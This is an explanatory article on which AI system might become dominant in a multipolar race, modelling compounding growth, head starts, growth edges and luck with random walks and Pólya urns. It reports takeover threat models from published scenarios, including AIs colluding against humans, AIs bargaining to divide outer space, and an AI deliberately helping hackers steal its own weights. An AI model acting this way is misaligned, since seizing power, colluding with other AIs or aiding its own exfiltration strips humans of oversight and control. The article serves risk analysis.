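# Luck and compounding growth: which AI system would end up dominant if several compete for power

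## What do compounding, luck and dominance mean when several AI systems compete?

In writing on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, a multipolar scenario is one in which several AI systems, or several projects built around them, hold comparable power. In a unipolar scenario, one system or project has no serious rival. The terms come from international relations, where scholars count centers of power and use "multipolar" only when there are more than two. The EA Forum wiki (2021) gives both this strict sense and a looser one, which covers any world with more than one center of power. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, uses the looser sense.

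AI systems grow as they compete, and their growth builds on itself. A more capable AI does more of the research behind the next AI, and better products bring in money for more chips. The effects of accidents compound in the same way, so the system that ends up dominant may be the best one, the one that started ahead, or just the luckiest.

Early writers mostly pictured a single winner. The history of the idea in Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests this was because many of them imagined an AI that ran on explicit code and could improve itself without long training, and so go from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks. The first project to do this would be too far ahead for others to catch. Large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, need long training, and Pimpale expects them to take months to years to get that far. That leaves time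 for several projects to advance at once and stay close together. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, starts from such a close race in its fictional story *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which a company named OpenBrain leads two American rivals by one month and a Chinese one by more than six.

### Dominance and takeover

The dominant system is the one that holds most of the relevant resources or capability among its rivals. Takeover means that one or more AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and in other respects, that is "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*).

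The technology needed for a decisive strategic advantage changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 but may fall short today. The power to destroy the world may also not be enough to rule it. Pimpale finds the definition too broad to test and proposes a narrower one, under which an actor has the advantage if it could on its own, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continued developing. Bostrom, by contrast, separated having the advantage from being willing to use it. Sotala also defines a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, at which an AI poses a risk of a global catastrophe with ten million deaths or more, whether or not it could rule afterwards.

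A decisive advantage depends on more than a system's size. A system could hold three quarters of the world's AI computing power and still face rivals with nuclear weapons. Conversely, Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that where attack is easier than defense, a fairly small edge in one crucial skill, such as biological warfare, might be enough.

Dominance over other AIs also does not determine who rules over humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers a state that gains a decisive advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Such a state could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy and put itself at the top. If the AI escapes control, it may end up at the top instead. The AI could have the same lead over rival AIs in both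 cases, but only the second is an AI takeover.

Takeover can also happen with no dominant system. The essay *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* distinguishes three cases by how much the AIs need to cooperate. In the first, one AI may be able to take over without help from others. In the second, no single AI can, but a group could if its members coordinated. In the third, many AIs seek power within the same period without coordinating, and humans lose control even though the AIs may be fighting one another. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a slower route, in which each AI does what its user intends, but competition pushes people to rely on AI for more and more until they lose control. This route doesn't quite fit the definition of takeover, since people agree to every step and nobody wants the result.

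### How a multipolar scenario can end

One AI may become dominant through compounding growth, until its rivals no longer matter, or by using force against them. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models the use of force as a race in which the first AI prepares an attack while the second, which started later, prepares a defense. The first wins if it can prepare its attack in less time than the second's delay and defense preparation combined. In a variant described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the developer of a superintelligence forcibly stops every other AI program.

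A second possibility is that a coalition of AIs takes over. In one of the two endings of AI 2027, the earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, an American AI and a Chinese AI agree to support each other's interests against humans. Their goals differ from each other's and from humanity's.

The AIs may also divide power. In the 2026 scenario, two AIs with goals of their own, Agent-4 and Deep-2, bargain with Elara-3, an AI that serves the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each, and humans keep Earth. The three then design another AI to enforce the bargain. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, but they can demand these large shares because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths and the risk of losing everything.

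Finally, humans and the AIs that serve them may keep control. The essay on first critical tries recommends working towards a world that stays strong enough, relative to each AI, that none could take over alone. But that defense may depend on powerful AIs, which might be able to take over together. The AI Futures Project wrote the second ending of AI 2027 by looking for the path most likely to leave humans in control, but says it does not recommend that path as a plan. None of these stories is evidence of how likely its ending is, but they show that how things end is a separate question from which system grew largest.

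A contest can also end before growth has determined which AI is strongest. Sotala imagines two AIs, each able to win a decisive advantage if it prepares for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act when its odds are highest, even if they are poor. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) offers a related conjecture, without proof, that even one of several AIs with an incentive to seize power could destabilize the whole system. An early end favors whichever AI is ahead at the time, which depends a good deal on chance.

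### Compounding and random shocks

Compounding is growth in which a system's gains are proportional to what it already has. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could work in AI. AI systems help design better software and chips, which are used to build better AI systems, and this progress attracts investment that pays for further improvements.

An example with invented numbers shows how chance affects compounding growth. Two identical AI systems, A and B, both start at size 100. Each month, each system has an independent 50% chance of growing by 20%, and otherwise stays the same size. Suppose A grows in eight months of the first year and B grows in five. A is then at 430 and B at 249, so A is 1.73 times as large. In the second year, each grows in six of the months, so A reaches 1,284 and B reaches 743. The ratio is still 1.73, but the gap between them has roughly tripled.

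Without compounding, the same tosses matter much less. If each head adds a flat 20 points, A has 260 points and B has 200 after the first year, and they have 380 and 320 after the second. The gap stays at 60 points, so A's lead shrinks from 30% to 19%. With compounding, the percentage lead from A's good first year lasts unless B later has a comparable run of better luck or something helps the weaker system catch up.

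Large gaps are also fairly common. After one year, there is an 84% chance that one of the twins is ahead and a 15% chance that it is at least twice as large as the other. After three years, the chance that one is at least twice as large is about 41%. The winner has no underlying advantage, though someone who saw only the final sizes might assume it did.

For real AI projects the coin stands in for many kinds of event:

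- a research idea that works better than anyone expected
- a training run that fails after months of computing
- a pause because a safety test turned up something alarming
- the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI
- a funding round that comes through, or doesn't

An event is "random" here if nobody could have predicted it from the size and quality of the system it hit, even if it had a cause. The 2026 scenario contains many such events. Hackers working for China steal OpenBrain's model and narrow a gap of more than six months. Later the American president orders OpenBrain to shut down its best AI, and then forces it to sell most of its computing power to a competitor. One of the thefts succeeds because Agent-4, the AI that the hackers take, let them in on purpose, but it is still bad luck for OpenBrain.

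Shocks change the ranking only if they affect some projects more than others. If a chip shortage cut every project's growth by the same factor, all of them would end up smaller, but the ratios between them would not change.

### Head start, growth edge and luck

A system can become dominant through a head start, a growth edge or luck. A head start means being larger or more capable at the outset. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure it as the time lag between the first AI and the second. A growth edge means growing faster than a rival of the same size because of better design, strategy or management. Luck is the difference between the random shocks that the system and its rival receive.

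The three are hard to tell apart after the fact, because a lead of 1.73 to 1 looks the same whatever produced it. But they behave differently over time, as the coin-tossing systems can show. In one case, A starts 20% ahead, which is one good month's growth. In the other, the two start level, but A has a growth edge because its coin lands heads 60% of the time. The table gives the chance that B, the weaker system, is strictly ahead in each case.

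| A's advantage | B ahead after 1 year | B ahead after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 45% |
| Head start of 20% | 27% | 36% |
| Growth edge (60% heads) | 24% | 16% |

After one year, the head start and the growth edge protect A about equally well. By the third year, the growth edge protects A better. The head start is a fixed amount, so the accumulated shocks become large compared with it and B's chances drift back towards even. The growth edge adds to A's lead every month and over time outgrows the shocks. These percentages follow from the invented numbers and are not a forecast about AI.

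The example also assumes that both systems gain 20% in a good month however large they are. Many writers on AI take seriously the possibility that larger systems would grow at a faster percentage rate than smaller ones. A head start, including one gained in a lucky month, would then speed up a system's later growth, and it would be much harder to distinguish the best system from the luckiest.

Whether anyone can predict the winner depends on which of these factors decides the contest. If it is the head start, the present rankings are the best guide. If it is the growth edge, predicting the winner requires studying how well each project is run. If it is luck, neither will help much. Whether effort affects who wins also depends on the deciding factor. Where a growth edge decides, better work improves a project's odds, and a safety measure that slows its growth a little every month may make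 it lose the lead. Where luck decides, the same measure barely reduces a careful project's odds, and a careless project may win anyway.

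## How long can luck decide who leads when growth is exponential?

The coin-tossing systems A and B roughly follow geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of compounding growth with chance in it. In this model, as Peters and Adamou (2018) define it in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, a quantity grows in each short stretch of time by a fixed percentage plus a random percentage from a bell curve, whatever its present size. Peters and Adamou add that, by the central limit theorem, almost any quantity with random percentage changes comes to behave this way in the long run, provided the changes have a finite average and spread. So over many months, the details of the coin matter little beyond the typical growth rate and the volatility σ, which is about 0.32 for the coins.

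### Two rivals

Growth multiplies a system's size, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. After t years, the logarithm of the size is its starting value, plus the typical growth rate times t, plus the sum of the yearly shocks. That sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ√t, where σ is the standard deviation for one year. Independent shocks partly cancel, so four years of them have four times the variance of one year but only twice the standard deviation. If σ is 0.5, a year one standard deviation better than typical leaves a system 1.65 times as large as it would typically be, and an equally bad year leaves it 1.65 times smaller. This σ is invented, as are the growth advantages in the examples that follow.

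Volatility makes a system's typical growth lower than its average growth. The review *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* gives the example of a firm that grows by 50% in one year and shrinks by 50% in another. Its average growth is zero, yet it ends 25% below where it started. Peters and Adamou give the general rule that if the average size grows at rate μ with volatility σ, the median system grows at only μ − σ²/2. The growth edge d is the difference between two systems' typical rates, so steadier growth can give a system part of its edge. If two projects have the same average growth but volatilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the steadier one has an edge of 0.2 a year.

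Subtracting B's logarithm from A's gives the log-ratio R. It starts at R0, A's head start, and drifts upwards by d each year. It also wanders at random with a spread of σ√(2t), where the 2 is there because both systems contribute shocks. In other words, R is a random walk with drift. A leads whenever R is above zero, and the chance of that at time t is

Φ( (R0 + d·t) / (σ√(2t)) )

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(1.28) is 90%.

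The growth edge protected the coin-tossing system better than the head start as time went on, because the edge accumulates in proportion to t and the noise only in proportion to √t, while the head start stays fixed. Even a tiny edge therefore wins eventually. If A starts twice as large as B and has no edge, it leads with probability 84% after one year, 62% after ten and 54% after a hundred. If B has the twofold head start and A has an edge of 0.1 a year, A needs about seven years to reach even odds of leading.

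For two systems that start level, with σ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Growth edge d (per year) | Better system leads after 1 year | after 5 years | Years until it leads with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 62% | 82 |
| 0.2 | 61% | 74% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 94% | 3.3 |
| 1.0 | 92% | over 99% | 0.8 |

An edge of 0.1 means that A typically gains about 10% on B every year. Over a few decades that would make an enormous difference to a company, but for a long time A's chance of being ahead is barely better than a coin toss. The last column uses the rule that the wait is about 3.3·σ²/d², so a fivefold larger edge shortens it 25-fold. Whether "a modest edge is enough" depends on its size and on how long the contest lasts. If Pimpale is right that the climb past human level will take months to years, the contest will be short. In two years an edge of 0.1 gives the better system a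 58% chance of being ahead, and an edge of 0.5 gives it 84%.

### How long a lucky lead lasts

The system that is ahead on a given date may still fall behind later. Schulte-Geers and Stadje (2016), in *Small drift limit theorems for random walks*, work out when a random walk with drift last crosses zero and how much time it spends on the side opposite its drift. Their formulas, applied to R with σ = 0.5 and an edge of 0.1, give an average of 50 years until the last change of lead, with the weaker system ahead for an average of 25 years. With an edge of 0.5, the figures are two years and one year. For the smaller edge, the last change comes within 23 years in half of all contests, but after 135 years in one in ten. For rivals who started level, the chance that the lead will change hands again is exactly twice the chance that the weaker system is ahead now. So when the better system has a 90%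 chance of being ahead, there is still a 20% chance of another change of lead.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, study a simpler contest, in which two agents compete for units of wealth that arrive one at a time and the more skilled agent always has the same, better chance of winning each unit. They conclude that the more skilled agent "quickly prevails", although they show that this changes once wealth attracts more wealth. The speed depends on the gap in skill. If one agent is twice as skilled as the other, their upper bound on the chance that the contest is still undecided falls by a ninth with each unit. If one agent is 5% more skilled, the bound takes nearly 1,200 units to halve.

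A contest between equal systems never ends, but one of them can hold the lead for a long time. Suppose two identical systems compete over ten periods. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* explains that the most likely outcome is that one of them leads in all ten, and the least likely is a five-five split, though most people would expect each to lead about half the time. The chances are 35% and 6%. Each new shock starts from where the last one left the system, so after a good first period it takes an equally bad one to bring the system back to level. In one out of five contests between identical systems, the lead never changes after the first tenth of the time.

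Strategy research often explains lasting differences in profit between firms by some hidden quality that the winners had from the start. In *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (2004), Denrell modeled identical firms that accumulate resources at random and found that lasting differences in profit were likely. Profits also persisted substantially in his model of competitors whose production costs follow a random walk. He concluded that persistent profit is not necessarily strong evidence of any prior difference between firms, though he did not claim that real firms are identical. The review reports that a later model by Henderson and colleagues fits actual profit records better by letting firms differ in how often their resources change, while keeping their average quality the same.

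A long lead by one AI project would be similarly weak evidence that it is the best. In principle, one could estimate a project's edge by separating the persistent part of its growth from the random part. *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (2026) splits each individual's growth rate this way, into a fixed trait that can represent talent and a noise term that can represent luck. But the noise averages out so slowly that, with σ = 0.5, it would take about 200 years of observations to distinguish an edge of 0.1 from zero at the usual standard of two standard errors.

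### Would faster progress settle the contest sooner?

Few people expect AI projects to compete for 82 years at today's pace. If AI speeds up its own development, a decade of progress may fit into one year. All these waiting times then shrink tenfold, but only if everything that would happen in ten ordinary years, including the good decisions, failed training runs and lucky ideas, happens in one. In that case, the edge rises from 0.1 to 1 a year, and the variance of the shocks also rises tenfold, which takes σ from 0.5 to about 1.6. The better system then has a 90% chance of leading after 8.2 years instead of 82.

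If only the shocks speed up and the edge stays at 0.1, the wait becomes ten times longer, about 820 years. This could happen if AI did most of the research at every project, so that the quality of the human teams mattered less but a lucky discovery still brought an immediate gain. In a third case, each gain or setback becomes ten times as large in logarithms but no more frequent. Then d and σ both rise tenfold, and the odds at any given date stay the same, though the gaps become far wider. The number of years is therefore a poor guide to how much luck matters. It is better to ask how much growth will happen before the contest ends and how much of it will reflect quality.

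A contest may also end when the gap reaches a certain size, whatever the date. Suppose the first system to become ten times as large as its rival wins for good (R = 2.3). If the two start level and σ = 0.5, a system with an edge of d = 0.1 wins 72% of these contests, which last about ten years on average. With an edge of 0.5, it wins 99%. In general, the better system's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−d·b/σ²)), where b is the log-ratio at which the contest ends. Speeding up the whole process multiplies d and σ² by the same factor, so this chance stays the same.

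The smaller the lead that confers a decisive strategic advantage, the more often the worse system wins by luck. With an edge of 0.1, the better system wins 57% of contests that end at a twofold lead, 72% at tenfold and 86% at a hundredfold. If, as Sotala argues, a small advantage in one crucial skill could be enough, the contest would end near a twofold lead.

### Many identical rivals

With more than two systems, chance can also concentrate resources even if no system is better than the rest. *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth* (Fargione, Lehman and Polasky, 2011) simulates 100,000 entrepreneurs with equal talent and starting capital. Each year, every entrepreneur earns an independent random return and reinvests all of it. Over time, the share of wealth held by any top fraction, however small, approaches 100%. The speed depends on how much returns vary,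 not on their average, so wealth concentrates whether the economy is growing, stagnant or shrinking. It also concentrates when the entrepreneurs differ in skill.

In one of their simulations, the richest 1% hold 40% of the wealth in year 50 and 90% in year 150. The article gives the variance of returns in this run as 0.3, but its formula produces those dates only if 0.3 is the standard deviation (σ). With σ = 0.5, the formula gives about years 17 and 52.

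A race between AI projects has perhaps ten serious entrants, so a "top 1%" means nothing there. What matters is when a single system comes to outweigh the others, and there is a simple rule for this. In a very large population, the average size is far above the typical size, because a few lucky systems pull it up. The longer growth continues, the luckier a system has to be to belong to the group that carries the average. After t years it needs shocks that add up to about σ√t standard deviations above the typical result. But among N systems, the luckiest one will be only about √(2·ln N) standard deviations above. When the first number overtakes the second, no system is lucky enough any more, and the total comes to depend on the single largest one and its closest followers. Setting the two equal gives

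t = 2·ln(N)/σ²

Peters and Adamou derive the same formula from a physicist's model of disordered magnets, in which a similar freezing happens below a critical temperature. For ten systems, it gives about 18 years at σ = 0.5 and 4.6 years at σ = 1. The time grows only with the logarithm of the number of systems, so at σ = 0.5 the formula gives 37 years for a hundred systems and 55 for a thousand.

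The rule becomes exact only for very large N, and ten is not large. A rougher method, which estimates when the average of the N systems becomes unreliable, gives half the time, ln(N)/σ². Peters and Adamou mention it as a sketch, and *Ergodicity breaking in wealth dynamics* (2021) uses it to define the critical time. For ten systems at σ = 0.5, the rougher method gives 9 years and the rule gives 18. The leader's share also grows gradually. If ten systems are placed at the average positions of ten draws from a bell curve, the leader holds roughly 20% of all resources after one year, half after 12 years and 60% after 18. So chance alone would typically produce a dominant system between 9 and 18 years.

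An edge also gives a smaller chance of leading when there are more rivals. Suppose one system has an edge of 0.1 over each of nine identical rivals, again with σ = 0.5. After five years it has a 19% chance of leading the field, compared with 62% against a single rival. It is still the most likely leader, but one of the other nine will usually be ahead. An edge of 0.5 raises its chance to 74%. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* points out that when only the highest result counts, a candidate with more variable results is more likely to come out on top. A project that takes larger gambles can therefore have the better chance of leading a large field early on, even though its volatility slows its typical growth.

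All this assumes that the systems don't take anything from each other as they grow. If they do, the weaker one can need a large advantage just to survive. Moukarzel (2011), in *Multiplicative Asset Exchange with Arbitrary Return Distributions*, models trade as a series of random transfers between pairs of agents, where each stake is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. If the poorer agent wins or loses half of its wealth in each exchange, it must win about 63% of the time, or one agent ends up with everything. If it wins 60% of the time, it gains on average from each exchange, but its typical wealth still shrinks.

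### Shared shocks and an unknown σ

Rival AI projects share much of their luck because they buy chips from the same few suppliers, read the same papers and raise money in the same markets. These shared shocks drop out of R, as the chip shortage did in the earlier example. If four-fifths of each system's variance is shared, the wait for a 90% chance at an edge of 0.1 falls from 82 years to 16, and at an edge of 0.5 it is only about eight months. Concentration by chance slows fivefold, so ten identical systems need 92 years instead of 18. This is consistent with the finding by Fargione and colleagues that booms and recessions across the whole economy did not slow concentration, because they added those swings without reducing the individual ones. It is a mistake to measure σ from the ups and downs of a single project and treat all of it as private luck.

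The larger problem is that nobody knows σ for AI projects. One reference point comes from Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, who estimated the volatility of the Dow Jones index of large American companies year by year for their study of wealth from 1917 to 2012. It was usually between 0.1 and 0.2, with an average of 0.16. An index averages out much of the luck of its members, so a single company, especially a young one, should be more volatile than that. Because σ enters every waiting time as a square, the results change enormously over the plausible range:

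| σ | Years to a 90% lead, edge 0.1 | Years to a 90% lead, edge 0.5 | Years until one of ten equals begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 8 | 0.3 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 3.3 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 328 | 13 | 4.6 |

At the volatility of a stock index, a system with a modest edge wins within a decade, and identical systems stay comparable for generations. At σ = 1, luck decides for centuries which of two slightly unequal rivals leads, and it makes one of ten equal systems dominant in under five years. These are illustrations, and an AI contest could fall at either end of the table or outside it.

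The bell curve is also doubtful. Data on ordinary firms partly support the basic model. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* reports that average growth does not depend on firm size and that systematic factors explain little of the variation. But very good and very bad years are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Rare large shocks take longer to average out, so in a short contest a single event, such as a breakthrough or a stolen model, could decide the outcome in a way the formula for R does not capture. Luck may also carry over from one year to the next. Fargione and colleagues found that wealth concentrates faster when a good year makes another one more likely.

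The review also reports that larger firms have steadier growth. If this is true of AI projects, an early leader is harder to dislodge than the model implies, because chance affects its growth rate less as it gets larger. But if something narrows the gaps between competitors, the ranking keeps changing. Burda and Kieburg (2024) found this in *Top Rank Statistics for Brownian Reshuffling* when they fitted such a model to lists of the world's richest people.

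## When size speeds up growth, does the better system win or the early leader?

The coin-tossing systems grew at the same percentage rate whatever their size. If larger systems grow at a faster percentage rate, which is called superexponential growth, the relative gap between two rivals widens even if neither has a growth edge or any luck. A system's gains are then proportional to its size raised to the power β, the feedback exponent, which measures how strongly size speeds up growth. At β = 1, growth is ordinary compounding, and at β = 2, a system twice as large gains four times as much.

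### Growth without chance

Davidson works through the case of β = 2 for national economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Output has recently doubled about every 30 years. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all human work, because countries could then turn output directly into more labor, which would produce more output, and so on. He adds that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. His equation for the size Y of an economy after t years is

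Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is the starting size and k is a constant that all countries share. In this equation, 1/Y falls by the same amount k every year, however large the economy is. When 1/Y reaches zero, the economy is infinitely large. No real economy can get there, so the equation can only hold for a while.

Suppose A starts 10% larger than B, at 1.1 against 1. Their reciprocals are 0.909 and 1, and the difference of 0.091 never changes. When A has grown tenfold, to 11, its reciprocal is 0.091 and B's is 0.182, so A is twice as large as B. When A has grown a hundredfold, it is 11 times as large as B, and at a thousandfold it is 101 times as large. In general, the ratio of A's size to B's is 1 + h·G, where h is A's head start as a fraction and G is the factor by which A has grown. A head start of 1% leads to the same gaps, but only after ten times as much growth.

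These numbers change a lot when the feedback is weaker. The table shows the size the leader reaches, as a multiple of B's, from the same 10% head start.

| A has grown | β = 1.1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenfold | 1.13 | 1.3 | 2 |
| a hundredfold | 1.16 | 2.2 | 11 |
| a thousandfold | 1.21 | 6.5 | 101 |

All three columns describe superexponential growth, but at β = 1.1 a 10% lead grows to only 21% after a thousandfold expansion. Predicting a runaway leader therefore requires knowing how much β exceeds 1 and for how long, not just that it does.

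### Trade and coalitions

In the Forethought essay, Davidson argues that growth speeds up with the size of the trading bloc, because countries that trade benefit from each other's growth. The equation seems to imply that the largest country outgrows all the others, but this assumes that each country grows on its own. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If all the other countries trade with each other, they form a bloc three times as large as the American economy, and by the time that bloc has grown tenfold, it is 21 times as large. The bloc with more than half of world output wins, and it may not include the largest country.

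Davidson replies that the country that leads in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. But under the equation, a bloc with only 51% of output has to grow about 220-fold before it is ten times as large as the rest.

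A leading country would also have to manage without some imports, such as advanced chips, which no country can make alone. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards, so it could threaten to stop trading to get favorable terms. It could also withdraw gradually. If output is doubling every few weeks, a few weeks of slower growth would matter little compared with lasting dominance.

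A winning coalition may be unstable, though. Suppose 100 people control equal parts of the economy and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form a bloc at all. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single government could stop its own economy from splitting. The objection he takes most seriously is that rivals can copy technology that the leader had to invent.

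When size speeds up growth, an AI project with 25% of the resources wins against five separate rivals with 15% each, but it loses if three of them pool their chips and research. Mergers and alliances could therefore matter more than which project is in first place.

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's cognitive labor, and then it would have to build factories and robots before a rival caught up. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against $400 trillion elsewhere, and has nine months. To overtake the rest of the world, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. He thinks a doubling time of about a year is more likely soon after AI matches human abilities, so he considers this outcome possible but unlikely.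 In a later note he raised his estimate somewhat, because AI would be more capable after a rapid burst of software progress than he had first assumed.

### Chance in a contest with feedback

A generalized Pólya urn adds chance to such a contest. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, introduce it with the example of car buyers choosing between combustion engines, hydrogen and batteries. New units, which could be customers, contracts or discoveries, arrive one at a time. Each goes to system i with probability proportional to α_i·k^β, where k is the number of units the system already has and α_i is its fitness. Fitness corresponds to the growth edge, so at equal size, a system that is 10% less fit grows 10% more slowly.

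Suppose two equally fit systems have three units and two units. At β = 1, the larger one has a 60% chance of getting the next unit. This equals its current share, so on average the shares don't change. At β = 2, the weights are 9 and 4, so its chance is 69%. Its share goes up on average, but almost a third of the time the smaller system gets the unit and draws level.

The mathematics is simpler if we treat the contest as a race between independent clocks, one for each system. A system with k units waits a random time for its next one, on average 1/(α·k^β), regardless of how many units the others have. The order in which units arrive across all the systems then has exactly the same probabilities as in the urn model.

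At β = 2 and α = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9, and so on. These infinitely many waits add up to about 1.64, so the system reaches infinite size at a finite moment, its explosion time. The system with the earliest explosion time collects infinitely many units while its rivals still have finitely many, which means that in the urn it wins every unit from some point on. Gottfried and Grosskinsky call this a strong monopoly. At β = 1, the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so nothing explodes. A strong monopoly is certain if the average waits have a finite sum for at least one system, and impossible otherwise. With the weights α·k^β, this means β must be above 1. According to *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024), the same condition applies if the strength of the feedback is random.

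The urn behaves very differently on the two sides of this threshold.

When β is below 1, the shares settle at fixed values that depend only on fitness and β, so the effects of a head start or early luck wear off. Between two systems, one that is 10% less fit ends up with 45% of the units at β = 0.5 and 26% at β = 0.9. The fitter system can become dominant without driving its rival out.

When β is exactly 1, the fittest system's share approaches 100% whatever the starting sizes, although the others keep gaining units forever. But this can take extremely long. If two systems start level and one is 10% less fit, the fitter one has to grow about ten-billion-fold to become ten times as large as the other. At β = 2, 91-fold growth is enough. If both are equally fit at β = 1, the shares settle at random values. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025), a review of these models, explains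 that every final split is equally likely if each system starts with one unit.

When β is above 1, one system gets a strong monopoly. Any of them can win, even the least fit or the smallest, and each system's chance of winning depends on the starting sizes.

*On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) finds the same threshold for two rivals of unequal fitness. Up to β = 1, the fitter one is certain to take the lead for good eventually. Above 1, it may lose, and the difference in fitness can, surprisingly, make the contest last longer. At β = 1.1, the chance that the lead will still change hands halves with each threefold increase in the number of units if the rivals are equally fit, but takes about a thousandfold increase to halve if one is fitter. When fitness differs, the tipping point between the two monopolies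 no longer lies at a tie, so the contest can stay near it for a long time with the less fit system ahead before the fitter one overtakes it.

When a monopoly forms in this model, the losers' share shrinks towards zero, but they may still be large in absolute terms. In a later paper, *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024) show that a loser's final size follows a power law. At β = 2, a loser is about ten times less likely to end up above 10,000 units than above 1,000. At β = 1.1, it is only about 20% less likely. So when feedback is barely strong enough for a monopoly, the losers can still grow very large before they stop.

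### How large a head start makes up for lower fitness

When β is above 1 and starting sizes are large, the system with the largest α·share^(β−1) is nearly certain to win. Gottfried and Grosskinsky derive this from the explosion times, which are how long each system would take to reach infinite size in the model. A system of size k takes about 1/((β−1)·α·k^(β−1)) on average, so the system with the largest α·k^(β−1) tends to explode first. The actual time stays close to this average if the system is already large. At β = 2, its standard deviation is about 19% of the average for a system of 10 units and 1.8% for one of 1,000 units.

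Suppose system A has a fitness of 1 and 45% of the units, and system B has a fitness of 0.9 and 55%. At β = 2, the values are 0.45 for A and 0.495 for B, so B wins despite its lower fitness. At β = 1.1, they are 0.92 for A and 0.85 for B, so A wins. The table shows how many times larger than its rival a less fit system must be at the start to win.

| β | 10% less fit | Half as fit |
|---|---|---|
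| 1.1 | 2.9 times as large | 1,024 times |
| 1.5 | 1.23 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 1.11 times | 2 times |

At β = 1.1, a modestly better system can therefore win even if it starts at little more than a third of its rival's size. At β = 2, an 11% head start for the rival cancels the same advantage. Quality usually decides the contest when β is just above 1, as it does at β = 1, but the early lead matters more as β rises.

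With exponential feedback, each extra unit multiplies a system's weight by a constant factor. If the factor is 2.7, a lead of about a tenth of a unit makes up for being 10% less fit. In a large market, any visible difference in share amounts to many units, so the larger system wins regardless of fitness, and almost immediately. Gottfried and Grosskinsky calculate that if three systems start with six, four and four units, the first has a 65% to 71% chance of getting every unit added after that.

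A better system may also be one that turns size into further growth more effectively, which means it has a higher β. This can make up for a huge gap in size. Gottfried and Grosskinsky report an earlier result that implies a system with β = 2 that starts with 20 units will probably beat one with β = 1.5 that starts with 1,000. The break-even point is about 16 units, if the two would have equal weight at a size of one unit. An AI project might have this kind of advantage if it used its AI much more effectively to do research. A small, well-organized project would then have better prospects than the table suggests, but only if its higher β lasted long enough for it to catch up.

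### When luck decides

The rule for large systems breaks down near a tie, because the randomness in the explosion times is then large enough to reverse the order. If two equally fit systems start with N + λq and N − λq units, where

q = √(N/(4β−2))

the larger one wins with a probability close to Φ(λ). As before, Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The formula becomes exact as N grows.

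At β = 2, a leader with 51 units against 49 has a 64% chance of winning. With 510 against 490 its chance is 86%, and with 5,100 against 4,900 it is over 99.9%. The leader holds 51% of the units in all three cases, but it is much more likely to win when the total is larger. Oliveira (2018), in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, shows that the lead needed for a given chance of winning grows only with the square root of the number of units. At β = 2, a 90% chance requires about 54 units against 46 in a market of 100, and 5,037 against 4,963 in a market of 10,000. Oliveira also works out the chance that the leader stays ahead throughout. From 51 against 49, it is only about 27%, so the two will probably draw level at least once before one wins.

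Luck matters most when progress comes in a few large steps. Suppose each unit is a major breakthrough, and two equally fit projects have made five and four of them. The leader is 25% ahead, but its chance of winning at β = 2 is only about 73%. In a market of 10,000 small units, a lead of less than 1% would give the leader the same chance.

Applying this to real projects requires counting independent gains, which are much harder to count than dollars or chips. For example, $10 billion raised in two funding rounds counts as two gains. A large AI project could therefore resemble the system with five units, if most of its lead comes from a few ideas and deals. Franchini makes a related point about markets at different stages. Two markets can have the same shares today, but chance can change the outcome much more in the younger one because more of its growth still lies ahead.

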